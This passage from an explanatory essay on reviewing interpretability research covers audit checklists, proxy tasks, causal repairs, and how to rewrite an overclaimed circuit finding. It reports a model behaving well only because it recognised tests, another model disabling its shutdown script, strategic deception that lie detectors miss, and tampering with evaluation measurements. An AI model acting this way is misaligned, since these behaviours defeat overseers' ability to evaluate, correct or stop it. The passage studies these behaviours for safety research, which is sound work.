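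Lan and colleagues also work through an audit of an imaginary study of a model that flags patients who may be having a heart attack. The study looks for the components responsible using activation patching, which copies activations from a run on the original description into a run on an altered one. The auditors define the behaviour, fix the version of the model and code, read the prompts, and check that the altered prompts are still fluent but make the model perform worse. They then confirm where the effects appear, record the baselines and reproduce the main results on new prompts. These steps all go well, but at the eighth of nine steps the auditors notice that the study measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When they use the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead, several components that seemed important have no effect or the opposite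 effect.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose patching a component lowers the logit for every output other than the two labels, and changes nothing else:

| Output | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | 9% | 1 | 24% |
| Non-urgent | 2 | 24% | 2 | 67% |
| Anything else | 3 | 67% | 0 | 9% |

The probability of "urgent" has nearly tripled, but "non-urgent" is still more likely by exactly the same margin. The component affects whether the model gives one of the two labels, not which label it gives.

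This can't happen if the model has only two possible outputs, because the probability of "urgent" then rises exactly when the logit difference does. An auditor who rejected a two-label classifier for using probabilities would be applying the rule where the reason for it doesn't hold. Authors can also follow a checklist by rote. They could satisfy an item about baselines with random circuits that almost any method would beat, or an item about sensitivity with two random seeds. Lan and colleagues warn of a "false sense of rigor" when a study passes. They regard guidelines as a minimum and want them open to revision, but the platform meant to improve them has no users yet.

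In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues ask authors to name the alternatives they have not ruled out and the settings to which their claim does not apply. Generic answers to these questions are easy to spot. But the checklist treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, while the instructions for the pilot study put "encodes" at the highest level, so two careful reviewers could reach opposite verdicts on the same sentence.

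### Judging by practical tasks

Others doubt that faithfulness is the right thing to review. Buck Shlegeris said that the disappointing results of causal scrubbing helped persuade Redwood's team to abandon interpretability research within months. Shlegeris did not think anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and preferred to judge methods by tasks such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to evaluate it. If a method that uses a model's internals does this better than the alternatives, it is useful even without a complete explanation.

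*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on fully reverse-engineering networks and now measures progress with "proxy tasks", objective tasks on current models that stand in for a larger safety goal. The main evidence was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which it had worked on for much of 2024. The team improved their reconstruction scores but could not say what a given reconstruction error meant for their usefulness. Practical tests were more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built from a few autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

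The DeepMind team's favourite example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it could tell that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with recognising tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The result mattered in practice, although it did not involve an explanation of any circuit. It was also ambiguous, because the direction might have included something that itself caused misbehaviour. The team considers this unlikely but says researchers should check for it.

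A simpler method may solve the task without explaining anything. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and had been told that it would shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. They did not need to examine its activations. The same change did not always work on some of OpenAI's Codex models, so a successful diagnosis of one model may not apply to another.

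The DeepMind team takes this as an argument for trying easy methods first. But if reading and prompting are enough to succeed at the task, success cannot be evidence for a mechanistic explanation. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, goes further, arguing that research will come to favour methods that beat simple baselines over methods that produce understanding. An explanation can be useful without being faithful. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with improving the design of later models, yet the standard account of those heads recovered only 35% of the loss when Redwood tested it.

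Practical tasks can also mislead. The DeepMind team warns that a lie detector might do well on a benchmark by catching only explicit statements like "I should lie now", and then miss strategic deception. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would produce success on the proxy but failure on the real goal. A reviewer then has to work out which internal explanation is right, which the practical approach was supposed to avoid. Lan and colleagues add that even to claim that steering "works", somebody has to define what working well means and test it on representative cases.

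The positions are closer than they sound, because the DeepMind team accepts prediction as a proxy task. An author can use an explanation to predict the effect of an intervention, then check the prediction. For the Mary and John circuit, a supporter of faithfulness would want the same kind of test. The disagreement is mainly about priorities, and a reviewer can accept that a method is useful without accepting the author's account of why it works.

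### Repairs that test an explanation

A repair can serve both purposes if the explanation specifies in advance what to change and what should happen. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability could become a way to evaluate models if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A falsifiable claim about a fault would identify a stable component, predict the effect of changing it and state what would count as failure.

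Editing a model's concepts has worked most clearly in concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts chosen by experts and then base their answers on them. In a study of knee arthritis, experts significantly improved a model's performance by editing the concepts it predicted from X-rays. The edits worked because the designers had forced the answer to depend on the concepts. Ordinary language models don't guarantee this dependence, and Lee and colleagues report that changing a supposed feature often affects several behaviours at once or works on some inputs but not on similar ones. In one case, a feature found in chat conversations and associated with refusing requests did not carry over to ordinary web text.

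They also describe how an ambiguous explanation could lead to the wrong repair. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio", and one neuron determines the masculine "El". Suppose all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest a biased translation, or to men, which would not. Both descriptions fit every training example. If the neuron responds to men, removing it to fix the bias might instead damage translations of "The doctor is the man", where the masculine is correct. Testing the repair on that sentence, and on sentences about men who aren't doctors, would help show which description was right.

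A successful repair is the strongest evidence when the author also predicted what would stay the same. If an edit fixes the target sentences but changes many unrelated answers, the explanation has probably missed other things the component does. If changing an equally large set of other components fixes the problem just as well, the repair does not support the explanation.

### Rewriting the conclusion

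The checklist by Joshi and colleagues has seven items, which help turn the original sentence into one that its evidence supports:

| Item | Answer for the 87% |
|---|---|
| What did the study measure? | The average logit difference between the two names, with and without the rest of the model's heads |
| What kind of evidence does the method give? | Interventional |
| What kind of evidence does the claim need? | For "understands who receives the drink", much more than one ablation |
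| Does the evidence match the claim? | No, so the author must weaken the claim or run more tests |
| Which alternatives remain? | Other circuits, other accounts of what the heads do, and a rule that ignores who receives anything |
| What did the researchers vary? | Names, places, objects and 15 templates, while later work by Miller and colleagues varied the ablation and found large changes in the score |
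| Where does the claim apply? | GPT-2 small, on sentences of this type |

The author could then write:

On sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small preferred the unrepeated name to the repeated one by an average logit difference of 3.56. Replacing the output of every attention head outside a 26-head circuit with its average over similar sentences that contain three different names reduced the difference to about 3.1, or 87% of the original. Under this ablation, the circuit is enough to produce most of the model's average preference for the unrepeated name. Other circuits might do equally well, and other kinds of ablation give different scores. The experiment did not test whether the model distinguishes the person who receives something from the person who gives it.

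If the author had correctly predicted the results of several transplants, including one that separates a signal about position from a signal about a name, the author could add, "On these sentences, the S-inhibition heads carry information about the position of the repeated name, and later heads use it." To use the word "understands", the author would still need evidence from sentences in which the recipient is not simply the name that appears once.
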